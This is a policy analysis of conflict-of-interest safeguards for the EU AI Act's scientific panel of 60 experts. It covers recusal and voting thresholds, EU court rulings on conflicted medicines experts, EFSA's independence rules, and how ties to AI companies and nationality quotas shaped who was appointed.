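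Members may start preparing a qualified alert on their own initiative, which weakens the check because the Commission then appoints no one and officials have no selection at which to look for conflicts. The secretariat still has a general duty to identify and manage conflicts, but it would have to step in after the work had begun. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The chair's role needs some care too, because the regulation does not provide for the case in which the chair has an interest in the task on which the Commission consults him.

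The public can see only part of this process. The Commission must publish members' names, CVs and declarations, as well as the panel's opinions unless they contain confidential material. It does not have to publish its decisions on conflicts of interest. A reader can therefore learn that a member owns shares in an AI company but may not learn whether officials kept her away from that company's case. The Commission's standard rules of procedure for expert groups require a written report of conflicts, for example in the minutes, and the panel could adopt the same practice. The Commission also asks search engines not to list the declarations, so a search for a member's name may not turn up her declaration.

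The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence and declarations. It seems easier to dismiss a member for concealing an interest than for having one. A member who buys €400,000 of shares in a provider and reports it the same day has done what the regulation requires. It is doubtful whether the AI Office could dismiss her for the purchase alone, so officials would have to deal with her conflict through recusal. A member who hides €12,000 of shares has a much smaller conflict but has clearly broken the rules and could be dismissed.

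### What recusal costs in votes

Article 18(1) requires a majority of "the members of the scientific panel" for a qualified alert, with no exception for members whom officials have excluded from the vote. Excluded members are still members, so the natural reading is that the threshold stays at 31. The table compares this with a rule that would count only the members allowed to vote.

| Members recused | Members who can vote | Share of them needed to reach 31 votes | Votes needed under a majority of those who can vote |
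|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52% | 31 |
| 5 | 55 | 56% | 28 |
| 10 | 50 | 62% | 26 |
| 15 | 45 | 69% | 23 |
| 20 | 40 | 78% | 21 |
| 29 | 31 | 100% | 16 |
| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 16 |

Suppose 34 of the 60 members support an alert about an OpenAI model, three more than the 31 needed to pass it. If officials recuse ten members, including four of the supporters, the alert fails with 30 votes, even though 60% of the members still allowed to vote support it.

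When the threshold stays at 31, a recused member has the same effect as a member who votes no. If a member with OpenAI shares wants to protect the company, she will vote against the alert, and excluding her helps OpenAI just as much. Recusal therefore does almost nothing about members who are too gentle with a provider. It changes the result only when the excluded member would have voted yes, so it mainly guards against members who are too keen on alerts, for example because their safety group benefits from alarming findings.

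Recusals also raise the share of available members needed to request a provider's documents. Twenty members must authorise a request, which is a third of the full panel of 60 but 40% of the remaining 50 if ten have to stay out.

The panel's rules of procedure might settle how to count recused members. They must cover voting and how to apply the principles of independence, and the European Commission must publish them, but the Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, did not mention any. The general rules for expert groups don't settle the question, because they also require a simple majority of "the members" and have no provision for members recused over a conflict.

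Even a clear rule of procedure might not be enough, so an amendment to Article 18 would be safer. The panel can add more specific procedures for alerts, but it probably can't lower a threshold that the regulation sets. If it issued an alert with 26 votes out of 50, the provider could argue that the alert was invalid. The provider would have good reason to do so, since an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as one with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

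Until then, officials could lose fewer votes by choosing narrower restrictions. A member with a conflict who is barred from serving as rapporteur can still vote. Officials could bar members from voting only when the interest is large and direct, such as the €400,000 of shares. Barring every member with a declared conflict from voting, as some critics would want, would look more impartial, but in a vote on an alert, a member's absence might help the company she is suspected of favouring.

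The regulation also allows a "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this for alerts, it would have to avoid counting a recused member's silence as agreement.

### What applicants need not declare

Several facts that would help officials fall outside the first seven questions.

| Missing information | How the gap could show in practice |
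|---|---|
| The amount of a grant, fee or shareholding | A €2,000 travel grant and a €2 million research grant look alike |
| A funder's own investments | A journalist discovers that a member's main funder owns shares in the company under examination |
| The companies behind a pooled fund | A member names the fund, and nobody notices that the provider pays into it |
| Talks about a future job | A member helps to question a provider in October and joins it in January |
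| Promises made on leaving a company | A former employee stays quiet in a discussion because she agreed never to disparage the company |
| An unregistered partner's job | A member lives with an engineer at the provider and has no close family interest to declare |

Talks about a future job are the hardest of these to deal with. A signed contract is clearly an upcoming activity and a recruiter's unanswered email clearly isn't, but two friendly interviews fall somewhere in between. A member who has had them may sincerely believe she has nothing to report because nothing has been agreed. The Commission could ask rapporteurs, before each task, whether they have discussed a job with the provider in the past six months. The question would take a minute to answer and would not exclude anyone from the panel.

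Testing contracts may be a more serious gap, because the ban probably doesn't cover any held by the groups that panel members Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave head. Question 3 covers "support", such as grants, sponsorships and fellowships. A fee for testing a model is payment for a service, so it arguably isn't support. The head of a testing group would have to name the group under question 2, because he takes part in its decisions, but he would not have to list its clients there. On this reading, he would have to declare free access to a provider's model but could leave out a large contract with the same provider.

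Question 8 is meant to cover whatever the other questions miss, and a careful applicant would mention the contract, the interviews or the unregistered partner there. But applicants have to notice what might look bad to a stranger and then disclose it in a document that the Commission will publish. Those who do so will seem to have more conflicts than applicants who gave the question less thought, and officials who count entries without asking about them could restrict the more honest applicant.

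## What court rulings and other EU agencies show about conflicted experts

The Commission can lose a court case because officials missed or accepted an adviser's conflict of interest. If the AI Office fined OpenAI on the advice of someone with a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI could ask the EU courts to annul the fine, and it would not have to show that the adviser had said anything unfair. Drug companies have already brought cases of this kind, and AI companies could use many of the same arguments.

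### The right to an impartial decision

Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, contains a right to good administration. This includes the right of people and companies to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially.

In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that impartiality has a subjective side, which concerns personal bias, and an objective side, which concerns appearances. The objective side requires an institution to offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias. A panel member who wrote to a friend that she wanted to see OpenAI ruined would fail on the subjective side, but OpenAI would need the letter to prove it. If she owned a large block of Anthropic shares and led a case against OpenAI, the company could argue the objective side from her published declaration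 alone. Most companies will argue the objective side because, as LexisNexis notes, actual bias is often hard to prove.

### The alcohol drug and the rival's investigator

D&A Pharma, a French company, applied in June 2018 to sell Hopveus, a drug against alcohol dependence. For medicines like this, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives a scientific opinion and the Commission then decides whether to allow the sale. The EMA's committee on human medicines gave a negative opinion on Hopveus in October 2019. D&A Pharma asked the committee to re-examine the drug and to consult its standing advisory group on psychiatry. The committee instead set up a special group of experts, stopped that group's work before it reached an opinion, and then convened another. In April 2020 the committee rejected the drug a second time, and the Commission refused permission in July.

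Two members of the last group had ties to other drug companies. Expert A, as the judgment calls him, was a consultant to Lundbeck and Janssen. Expert B was a principal investigator in the European trial of AD 04, another drug for alcohol dependence, which Adial Pharmaceuticals had developed.

D&A Pharma sued and lost in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. The judges thought the drugs weren't rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop. They added that the experts had reached their conclusions as a group, that neither man had led the group, and that the company could not point to anything either had said.

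On 14 March 2024 the Court of Justice rejected this reasoning on appeal. A patient may first cut down and later try to stop, so a doctor might well switch them from one drug to the other. The Court said the General Court should have considered this before ruling out competition between the drugs. If the drugs were rivals, Adial stood to gain from a refusal of Hopveus, and someone running Adial's trial should not have been in the group.

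The Court also said that issuing a collective opinion doesn't remove the problem of a conflicted expert, because any member can sway a confidential discussion, even one who never chairs it. The company doesn't have to prove that an expert behaved badly, which would be hard when it may not know what the expert said. The need for good scientific advice can justify some relaxation of the rules, but the EMA may not admit experts under inadequate restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

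D&A Pharma won, though for a different reason. The Court annulled the refusal because the committee had not followed the EMA's published guidelines, which said it would consult the relevant standing group whenever a company asked in good time and gave reasons. D&A Pharma had done both, and the committee had not shown that alcohol dependence fell mainly outside psychiatry. The Court did not need to decide whether the two drugs were rivals, so the ICCL slightly overstated the case when it cited the ruling to the Commission as a successful challenge over biased experts.

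The EMA still took the warning seriously. Eight days after the judgment, the drug company Eisai announced that the agency had annulled advice on its Alzheimer's drug, Leqembi, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). A group of neurologists had given the advice on 11 March, three days before the ruling. The EMA was worried about possible conflicts of interest among them and had no new concern about the drug. The approval process was delayed because the agency could no longer safely use the advice, even though it may have been sound.

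### The cancer drug and the university hospital

The Pharma Mar case arose from a much more remote tie. Pharma Mar, a Spanish company, wanted to sell Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The EMA's committee advised against approving it in December 2017. At the company's request, the committee consulted its oncology advisory group. Eleven experts and two patient representatives attended the group's meeting in March 2018. The committee kept to its view, and the Commission refused to authorise the drug in July.

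Two of the experts worked for an institute attached to a university hospital. One had chaired the meeting, and the other had declared that he was involved in developing rival products. The hospital controlled a cell therapy centre, which met the EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company. The General Court concluded that the hospital was therefore a pharmaceutical company. On that view both men worked for the industry, and the court annulled the refusal in October 2020.

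The Commission and the EMA didn't appeal, but Germany and Estonia did, with support from the Netherlands. They were less concerned about Aplidin than about how the General Court's reasoning would reduce the supply of experts. Under that reasoning, everyone employed at Tartu University Hospital or the Charité in Berlin worked for a pharmaceutical company. Tartu, Estonia's only university hospital, had 4,656 staff, of whom four made medicines. The Charité had 20,900, of whom at most 100 worked in its commercial manufacturing units.

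The appeals in joined cases C-6/21 P and C-16/21 P succeeded. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023) held that the EMA's definition does not cover universities and other research organisations, and that a university hospital is one of these even if it controls a small manufacturer. People who work for or collaborate with the manufacturer are still excluded as experts. The Court accepted that a blanket exclusion risked a shortage of specialists, particularly for rare diseases and advanced treatments, because university and hospital staff made up the most important part of the EMA's network of experts.

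The hospital figures are good evidence that the General Court's rule was far too broad. They are weaker evidence of a shortage, because they don't show how many myeloma specialists would still have been eligible. The Court of Justice referred only to a risk of a shortage, which was enough for interpreting a definition.

The Court sent the case back to the General Court. The Commission reviewed the experts' interests and found that one of them had a more direct tie, having taken part in early tests of Cellprotect, a competing cell therapy, according to European Biotechnology's *EMA-Gate*. It then withdrew its refusal, and the General Court closed the case and ordered the Commission to pay Pharma Mar's legal costs, as MedPath's *European Commission to Cover PharmaMar's Costs in Plitidepsin Case Against EMA* reports.

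The two rulings are more consistent than they first appear. The Court gave weight to a possible shortage of experts when the expert's only link to the industry was a large employer with a small commercial unit, but very little when the expert was working on a competitor's product.

### How far the rulings apply to AI advice

Article 41 binds the Commission whatever it regulates, so a provider facing a fine or a stricter classification has the same right to impartial treatment as D&A Pharma had. The Commission could not defend a decision simply by saying that the scientific panel advises and the Commission decides. The experts in the Hopveus case also only advised, and they were further from the decision. They advised a committee, which drew up the agency's opinion before the Commission acted.

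A legally valid appointment does not protect the later decision from challenge either. The AI panel's ban probably doesn't cover contracts held by a member's testing group, but the EMA's policy is based on what the expert does. Under that policy, advice to a drug company counts as consultancy "regardless of contractual arrangements", even if it is unpaid. If a member tested OpenAI's models through her group and then led a case against Anthropic, Anthropic's lawyers would certainly compare her with Expert B, and they could challenge the decision without disputing her right to sit on the panel.

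The small number of leading AI companies would strengthen an objection to an expert with ties to a competitor. The European Medicines Agency's policy treats such ties as most serious when a drug has only one or two rivals, because in a crowded market no single company gains much when another's drug is refused. Only a few companies build the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so a setback for one could greatly benefit another.

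Universities are a harder case. The Pharma Mar ruling suggests that a professor should not lose her place on the panel because her university runs an admissions chatbot. But the EMA had expressly excluded universities from its definition of a company, and the AI Act's definition of a provider does not exclude them. The Commission could rely on the ruling's aim of balancing impartiality against expertise, but its position would be stronger if it wrote the exclusion into the panel's rules.

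The ruling on published promises matters as much as the ruling on conflicts. If the panel's rules of procedure require a member with a conflict to leave the room and she stays, a provider could object to the broken promise as well as to the conflict. The call for applicants poses a similar risk because it seems to exclude anyone with any contract with a provider. A provider might argue that the Commission ignored this condition by appointing someone with such a contract. That argument is weaker than D&A Pharma's, because the EMA had made its promise to companies seeking approval, whereas the Commission addressed its call to candidates. The Commission would still do well to publish only conditions it means to apply.

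Other parts of the comparison are less certain. The Court emphasised that the experts' opinion could be decisive for the outcome, whereas much of the panel's early work has been lighter, such as suggesting questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the AI Office had its own evidence and would have asked the same questions anyway, a court might find that one conflicted member's suggestion made no difference. The Commission would find that much harder to argue if she had been the rapporteur whose report supplied the main finding.

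The panel's size may matter too, because one person has less influence among 60 than among the 11 experts who discussed Aplidin. But the Court rejected the idea that conflicts matter only for people in leading roles. A panel of 60 will also do much of its detailed work in small groups, where a conflicted member would have more influence.

Lawsuits also protect against only one kind of bias. A company will sue if an adviser seems hostile or has ties to a competitor, but it has no reason to complain about one who went easy on it. A competitor or a member of the public may find it hard to challenge a decision to close a case. Officials who think only about losing in court would therefore worry too much about advisers who have criticised OpenAI and too little about those sympathetic to it.

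### The conflict rules for food and medicines experts

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks from food, pesticides and additives. Like the EMA, it relies heavily on outside scientists and has spent years arguing about their ties to industry. Its independence rules date from 2017. Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023), a study for EFSA, describes how they worked over the following five years. The EMA rules in the table are those of October 2016, which applied in both court cases.

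| Tie | EFSA | EMA | AI scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job in the industry | Barred | Barred, except as an expert witness | Barred |
| Current shares | Barred | Barred, except as an expert witness | Declared above €10,000; officials decide |
| Past job or consultancy | Two-year wait; five years for a chair or vice-chair who worked in industry | Restrictions can last three years, sometimes longer | Declared for five years, with no waiting period |
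| Research money from companies | Allowed up to 25% of the expert's research budget in the group's field | Leading a company's drug trial limits work on that drug | Declared; officials decide |

The older agencies are stricter about shares and past jobs. An engineer who left OpenAI in August 2025 could apply to the AI panel in September, but someone leaving a food company would have to wait until 2027 to join EFSA's experts. The European Chemicals Agency's rule on shares is closer to the AI panel's, with the same €10,000 threshold. The agency set it that high because so many industries use chemicals, although this partly goes against advice the European Ombudsman gave in a similar case.

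EFSA and the EMA offset some of this strictness by matching restrictions to the task. EFSA bars anyone with a current industry job or industry investments from its scientific groups, but it checks other ties only against the group's work. A scientist who recently advised a dairy company might be unsuitable for a group on milk but suitable for one on plant diseases. Under the EMA's policy, a consultant on a single drug could join an advisory group if they stayed out of all work on that drug, but a consultant with a general role for a company could not join. Since the D&A Pharma ruling, the single-drug consultant also has to stay out of cases about rival drugs.

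The European Parliament has repeatedly asked EFSA to consider experts' ties to any company whose products it assesses, even if those ties are unrelated to the subject of the expert's group. Economisti Associati thought this would severely reduce EFSA's access to the experts it needs. The AI panel has less room to judge ties by subject, as EFSA does, because one model may raise questions about cyber-attacks, biological weapons and manipulation. An expert who can't be trusted on OpenAI's cyber risks probably can't be trusted on its other risks either. Officials can keep experts off work on companies they have ties to, but only if those ties don't cover most of the leading companies.

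### How many food experts had ties

Corporate Europe Observatory's *More than half of experts at the EU food safety authority* (2013) found that almost 60% of EFSA's panel members had direct or indirect links to industries the agency regulates. Research Professional News' *Conflict of interest remains on food safety panels* (2013) put the number at 122 out of 209. EFSA's board chair, Sue Davies, replied that the board was confident its policy was robust.

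The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory repeated the exercise in *Recruitment Errors* (2017). It reviewed the CVs of all 211 panel members, along with their declarations as downloaded in December 2015, and found that 46% had a financial conflict. It counted a direct conflict if an expert or her research team had received money from a regulated company in the past five years, or if she owned shares in one. An indirect conflict usually meant a position in an organisation that got more than 20% of its funding from such companies. The group found direct conflicts for 26.5% of the experts and indirect ones for 30.3%. It first reported that more than 16% had both, then corrected this to 10.9%, which is consistent with the 46% total.

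One of the experts counted was a vice-chair of the pesticides panel who received research funding from the pesticide industry's lobby group. Another had a close relative who coordinated quality management at Nestlé. The two count equally, although most people would worry much more about the first.

EFSA's rules permitted many of these ties, so the 46% does not measure rule-breaking. The campaigners applied a stricter standard, which covered five years and every company that EFSA regulates. They thought "the norm should be zero", according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017). EFSA disagreed, and its draft policy kept the check limited to each panel's subject so as not to "hinder the availability of expertise". Corporate Europe Observatory, which quotes the draft, calls this concern unsubstantiated.

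By that count, EFSA would have had to replace about 97 of its 211 experts to meet the campaigners' standard. That is a lot of people to find, especially if those replaced were concentrated in a few specialities. But perhaps half the experts would have met a very strict test even though EFSA had not selected them by it. (The true number is uncertain because some declarations were too vague to assess.) The count covers only people EFSA had appointed, so it doesn't show whether another 97 qualified scientists were available.

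The reappointments suggest that EFSA had not tried very hard to find replacements with fewer conflicts of interest. Of the experts, 52% had also served in the previous term, and 59% of those had conflicts in the 2013 count, almost the same share as among all experts at the time. If EFSA had been looking for such replacements, the share among those it kept should have been lower.

### What happened when EFSA tightened its rules

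EFSA's 2017 policy introduced longer waiting periods and stricter limits on company money, so it comes close to testing whether strict rules leave too few experts. Economisti Associati found that recruitment had become harder. EFSA staff and long-serving experts told the evaluators that the rules had excluded very valuable people, particularly in areas where companies pay for most of the research. Some scientists may also have stayed away because they did not want EFSA to label an ordinary collaboration a conflict of interest.

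EFSA lets "hearing experts" answer a group's questions but not draft its opinions or vote. It mostly uses this role for people whose ties rule out full membership. Hearing experts' share of all declarations of interest rose from 4.5% in 2018 to 10.8% in 2022, which suggests that EFSA increasingly needed knowledge it couldn't find among eligible experts. But there are no figures from before the new policy, so it is unclear how much of this need the policy caused.

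EFSA can grant a waiver that lets a conflicted expert join a working group as a full member if she is essential and it can find no suitable alternative. It granted fewer than 12 waivers a year, for about 0.3% of the declarations it checked, and the number fell over time. Either EFSA could nearly always find someone else, or it preferred to do without the best expert than to defend a waiver to the European Parliament. Both explanations are plausible for an agency that had only recently repaired its reputation.

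The evaluators also surveyed people who worked with EFSA and received 256 replies. Of the respondents, 46% saw a high or moderate risk that the policy would stop EFSA from attracting leading experts, and 39% saw little or no such risk. Among those who had worked with EFSA for more than five years, 55% saw a substantial risk, compared with 31% of the others. Their long experience makes their view worth more, but many of them also had to fill in the policy's forms and obey its limits. Only 7% of those invited replied, and people annoyed by the rules may have been more likely to reply.

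The same survey gives little sign that the science suffered. Four in ten respondents couldn't judge whether the quality of EFSA's work had changed since 2017, and most of the others thought it had improved. People inside the organisation may judge its work generously. Even so, the evidence fits the conclusion that the rules made good experts harder to recruit, but EFSA mostly coped.

Scientists also had reasons unrelated to the independence rules for staying away from EFSA. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2017 that EFSA paid experts €385 for a day's meeting, and that national food safety bodies were increasingly reluctant to release their staff. Much of the data that EFSA's experts saw belonged to companies, so young scientists could not use it in the publications they needed for their careers. The AI panel has a similar problem, since it pays members only for certain tasks and some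 of what they read is confidential. If good candidates don't apply, officials could easily blame the independence rules and overlook the pay and confidentiality terms.

Checking experts' ties takes few staff. EFSA expected its independence work to need about 6.5 full-time employees a year from 2024, to cover 528 experts as well as contractors and its own staff. At that ratio, a panel of 60 would need less than one full-time employee.

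### Whether ties change how experts vote

Neither of the campaigners' counts of ties compares how experts with and without ties voted, so the counts don't show how ties affect advice. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the scientific literature very clear that financial conflicts affect the conclusions people reach, citing a 2017 article in the medical journal JAMA. The Cochrane review of medical studies that Bak-Coleman cited supports part of that claim, but it concerns research that companies paid for. An expert who once took a grant from a company and now votes on its rival's product is in a different position.

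Secrecy makes such a comparison difficult in the EU. In the D&A Pharma case, the General Court admitted that it could not determine how much influence Experts A and B had, because their group's discussions were confidential. The Court of Justice responded by ruling that the appearance of bias is enough. Its rule would therefore stand even if most conflicted experts were proven to vote exactly like their colleagues.

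The scientific panel could produce better evidence over time by publishing each member's vote on qualified alerts next to the declarations of interests. Researchers could then check whether members with ties to a company were less likely to vote for an alert about it, though they would need many alerts to get meaningful results. Published votes would also expose members to pressure from companies and funders, which might outweigh the value of the study.

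### Where the comparison with AI fails

EFSA can recruit from a large public research system. By 2023 it had classified 762 bodies as public institutions, and EU countries had designated 320 organisations to help with its work. A toxicologist can spend her whole career at such institutions without taking money from a food company. Experts on frontier AI have far fewer such institutions to work at, because companies build nearly all the leading models and many outside testers depend on those companies for access to them.

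Waiting periods also erode experts' knowledge more when a field moves quickly. Under its policy, the EMA tries to balance the length of a restriction against "maintaining the experts' knowledge". A food scientist who left Nestlé in June 2024 would still have known her subject after a two-year waiting period. An engineer who left OpenAI in the same month, and had no access to its models afterwards, would have reached the AI panel in June 2026 without having tested any model released in the past two years. She would still have valuable knowledge of how companies run such tests, but she might not know how the newest models behave in them.

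These differences make EFSA's experience a rather optimistic guide to recruiting independent experts on frontier AI. Economisti Associati found recruitment hardest where private companies led the research, and companies lead frontier model development much more than food science as a whole. EFSA could also appoint a slightly less specialised scientist from a public laboratory. For a question about how a model broke out of its test environment, the nearest independent substitute may know much less than the excluded expert.

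The comparison fits other parts of the panel's work better. Biologists who understand dangerous pathogens, and security researchers who understand computer networks, can learn much of what they know in public laboratories and universities. For those subjects, the Commission could probably adopt a waiting period much like EFSA's and still recruit the experts it needs. The same wait would make it hardest to recruit specialists in testing the newest models, who are also the most likely to have worked for a provider.

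## Whether enough qualified experts were left to appoint

The Commission filled all 60 seats on the scientific panel in June 2026, so the ban on company ties left it with enough people to appoint. It is harder to tell whether the ban kept the best candidates off the panel. Nationality rules also narrowed the Commission's choice, for reasons unrelated to independence.

### Two forecasts of the supply

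In a September 2024 letter, the ICCL told the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest and expected that Europe's publicly funded academics could fill the panel. In a footnote, it acknowledged that there might be too few experts without conflicts. In that case, it said, the Commission should consider conflicted experts for the Advisory Forum but still keep them off the panel.

Zenner disagreed in October 2025, writing in a personal capacity almost seven weeks after applications closed. He argued that the best people in AI often have some link with industry, such as a research grant, a red-teaming contract or policy work. He thought this acceptable if a "decent number" of members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. He worried more that the panel would get the wrong kind of expert. Earlier EU expert groups had consisted of AI generalists, with mixed results. He wanted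 specialists who had tested AI companies' models as outsiders, including people in their 20s and 30s.

The law already ruled out part of what he was prepared to accept, since the ban covers candidates who personally have a red-teaming contract with a provider. He also didn't say how many members without ties would be enough. Based on the voting rules, one possible answer is 31 of the 60, because they could issue a qualified alert by themselves and the other 29 could not.

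Such a majority protects votes but does little to protect work done in small groups. Both the Ombudsman and the Court of Justice have refused to accept that a member's conflict of interest is harmless just because the member is part of a group.

The ICCL wanted any conflict of interest to make a candidate ineligible, but officials decide which declared interests are conflicts. Its rule would exclude few people if officials counted only large personal stakes, but could exclude more than half the AI professors at some universities if they counted every company grant to a laboratory. The two sides really differ over cases like the professor with a Microsoft grant, and the ICCL gave no figure for how many such professors Europe could do without.

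### What other groups asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), a November comment on the draft regulation, described advanced expertise on AI risks as "generally scarce globally". The claim is plausible, although the institute campaigns on those risks and presumably wants many people who study them on the panel. To address the scarcity, the institute proposed leaving room for experts from outside Europe. It did not ask for looser rules on company ties, and it wanted the Commission to publish declarations of interests within two weeks.

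The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, also thought geography was the problem. Its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) warned that some expertise in high demand might exist only in certain regions, and said the limit of three experts per country should take account of this. ACM also thought the Commission should work out what the panel would do before deciding how many members it needed.

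*Feedback of ACT* (2024), from ACT | The App Association, which speaks for small software companies, called for experts from every part of the market, including small businesses, who would understand how hard it is for a small firm to comply. But the people who know this from daily experience mostly work for such firms, and a firm that sells an AI product is a provider, which counts against their independence. The Commission gave small companies places in the Advisory Forum instead.

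None of the three asked the Commission to relax the rules on company ties, even though the draft they were commenting on was stricter about financial interests than the final regulation. This is weak evidence that the rules were tolerable.

### How nationality narrowed the choice

At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these 30 countries gets at least one seat, if someone qualified applies, and at most three. Zenner blames national governments for the quotas. The Commission needed their approval for the regulation, and he says they used this to pressure the Commission.

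The European Commission's list gives every member's nationality, and the seats divide as follows.

| Members per country | Countries | Total members |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | The other 14 EU countries, Iceland, Norway | 16 |
| None | Liechtenstein | 0 |
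| Outside the EEA | Britain, Canada and the United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

That makes 49 members from the EEA and 11 from elsewhere, one short of the maximum of 12. The Swiss member takes one of the 12 outside places because the regulation doesn't include Switzerland with the EEA countries. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) described the rule slightly inaccurately by referring to the EU and the European Free Trade Association, which would include Switzerland, and Zenner counts Switzerland too.

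The upper limit on members from each country probably excluded more good candidates than the number of weak ones the lower limit let in. Seven countries reached the maximum of three members, including the five most populous in the EU. Those five have about two-thirds of the EU's people and a quarter of the panel's seats. A fourth excellent German applicant would most likely have gone onto the reserve list, however independent she was.

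Zenner doubted whether countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert ready for this work. Both now have a member, and outsiders can't easily tell whether either would have won a seat in open competition. But a country's only member is not necessarily weak. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is its only Irish national. Liechtenstein's place is empty, which suggests that the Commission did not appoint just anyone to fill every country's place.

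Under the European Commission's call, both limits apply only if the panel can still cover the relevant areas of expertise well enough. The Commission could have argued for a fourth Frenchwoman if she had been the only available specialist in some subject, but it never went above three. Either it found the expertise it needed within the limits, or it didn't want to justify a fourth French seat to the 26 other governments.

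Because the quotas are based on nationality, they have some odd effects. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin take up three of the outside places because they are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, although the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced their selection. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo count as Irish, Italian and Spanish, although they belong to a research centre at the University of Cambridge, outside the EU.

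The ban on company ties and the limits on nationality overlap, so it is easy to blame the wrong one. Developers in the United States and China built 80 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and nationals of those countries have three seats between them. If the Commission had dropped the ban and 20 American engineers at OpenAI had applied, it could have appointed only one of them, because 11 of the 12 outside places were taken. To appoint a second, it would have had to turn away someone like Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Relaxing the ban alone would mainly have helped Europeans who work for AI companies, and even then a Polish engineer would have needed one of Poland's three seats.

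Gender mattered less, because the Commission preferred the under-represented gender only when candidates were equally qualified. This rule should not have reduced the panel's expertise.

### Applications and the reserve list

Zenner wrote that the call had attracted "hundreds" of applicants. The University of Hamburg (2026) put the number at more than 1,000 when it announced that its professor Judith Simon had won a seat. The Commission gave no figure in its own announcement. If the university is right, fewer than 6% of applicants succeeded. Competition for the Advisory Forum was much lighter, with the Commission choosing 174 members from more than 700 applications, or about one in four.

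A thousand people applied for the 60 seats, but that total is a poor measure of how many qualified experts were available. It includes people who had no realistic chance, since applying took only a CV, a motivation statement of up to two pages and a declaration of interests. Many applicants may have known a great deal about AI in general but very little about the newest models. The total also leaves out the people the ban affected most, because company employees had to resign before they could apply.

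The length of the reserve list would be better evidence. Everyone who met the criteria but didn't get a seat goes onto it, so it shows how many more qualified and eligible people the Commission could have appointed. The Commission does not appear to have published that number. It could do so without naming anyone, and it could add how many applicants it rejected solely for a company tie. Ten such rejections would mean the ban did little damage among those who applied, while 200 would mean the next call needs different wording.

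Even a long reserve list could be hard to use. When the Commission replaces a member, it must aim to preserve the panel's expertise, geographic representation and gender balance. A French expert on the list can't normally replace a Maltese member, because France already has three. Two non-Europeans can't replace two Europeans, because that would leave only 47 members from the EEA. The Future of Life Institute opposed filling vacancies from the list. It preferred a fresh call each time, to reach people who had been too busy to apply before or had gained experience since. The field moves fast, so a list drawn from applications made in September 2025 could be rather dated by 2028.

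Besides meeting the conditions on ties and nationality, candidates needed professional experience and "proven scientific impact". This suits professors, but someone who has spent five years testing unreleased models under confidentiality agreements may know more about containment than most professors and have very little public work to show for it.

### Where the members come from

Most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, according to the European Commission. The rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research organisations or civil society. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten panel members among its affiliates. This fits the ICCL's forecast that Europe's universities could supply a panel.

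Members' public careers show their ties less precisely than their declarations do, but they show that the ban did not exclude people who had worked at the companies. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Karl Tuyls used to work at DeepMind, where Adam Gleave interned twice. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year before the application deadline, so a two-year waiting period like the one for food safety experts would have kept him off the panel.

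The panel also includes people from testing groups, among them Gleave of FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. These are the outside evaluators Zenner had asked for. Most of them would probably have been ineligible under the ICCL's proposal, depending on how officials interpreted "conflict".

Members' careers show much less about their financial interests. Their declarations are needed to count how many own shares in AI companies and how many depend on company or philanthropic grants. Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because the form doesn't ask for amounts.

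The four code chairs on the panel (Anderljung, Bengio, Castets-Renard and Samwald) come from four different working groups, so the panel has someone who knows the drafting history of each part of the code. This is useful when a provider claims that a commitment was never meant to cover its case. Nearly a third of the people who wrote the code now also advise on enforcing the law behind it. Outsiders can't tell whether the other nine applied to join the panel.

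Five of the 60 members, including the chair, have also belonged to the same research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo are there now, and Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto used to be. Nothing about this is improper, and researchers at one centre may disagree about a great deal. But Zenner's condition was that the panel should be impartial as a group, and checking members for company money would not reveal this kind of shared background.

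### Coverage of the eight areas

The European Commission's call listed eight areas of expertise and required each candidate to know at least one, so in theory all 60 members could have had the same specialism. For each area, the table lists one or two members as examples of those with a relevant background, based on their public careers. It also compares the areas with the topics that the panel began to define in November 2026.

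| Area in the call | Examples of members | Among the first topics? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Hernández-Orallo, Hobbhahn | Yes |
| Methods of risk assessment | Samwald | Not as a separate topic |
| Technical ways to reduce risk | Bengio | Not as a separate topic |
| Misuse and risks from deployment | Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu (biological risks) | Yes |
| Cyber-attacks using AI | Vincent Lenders | Yes |
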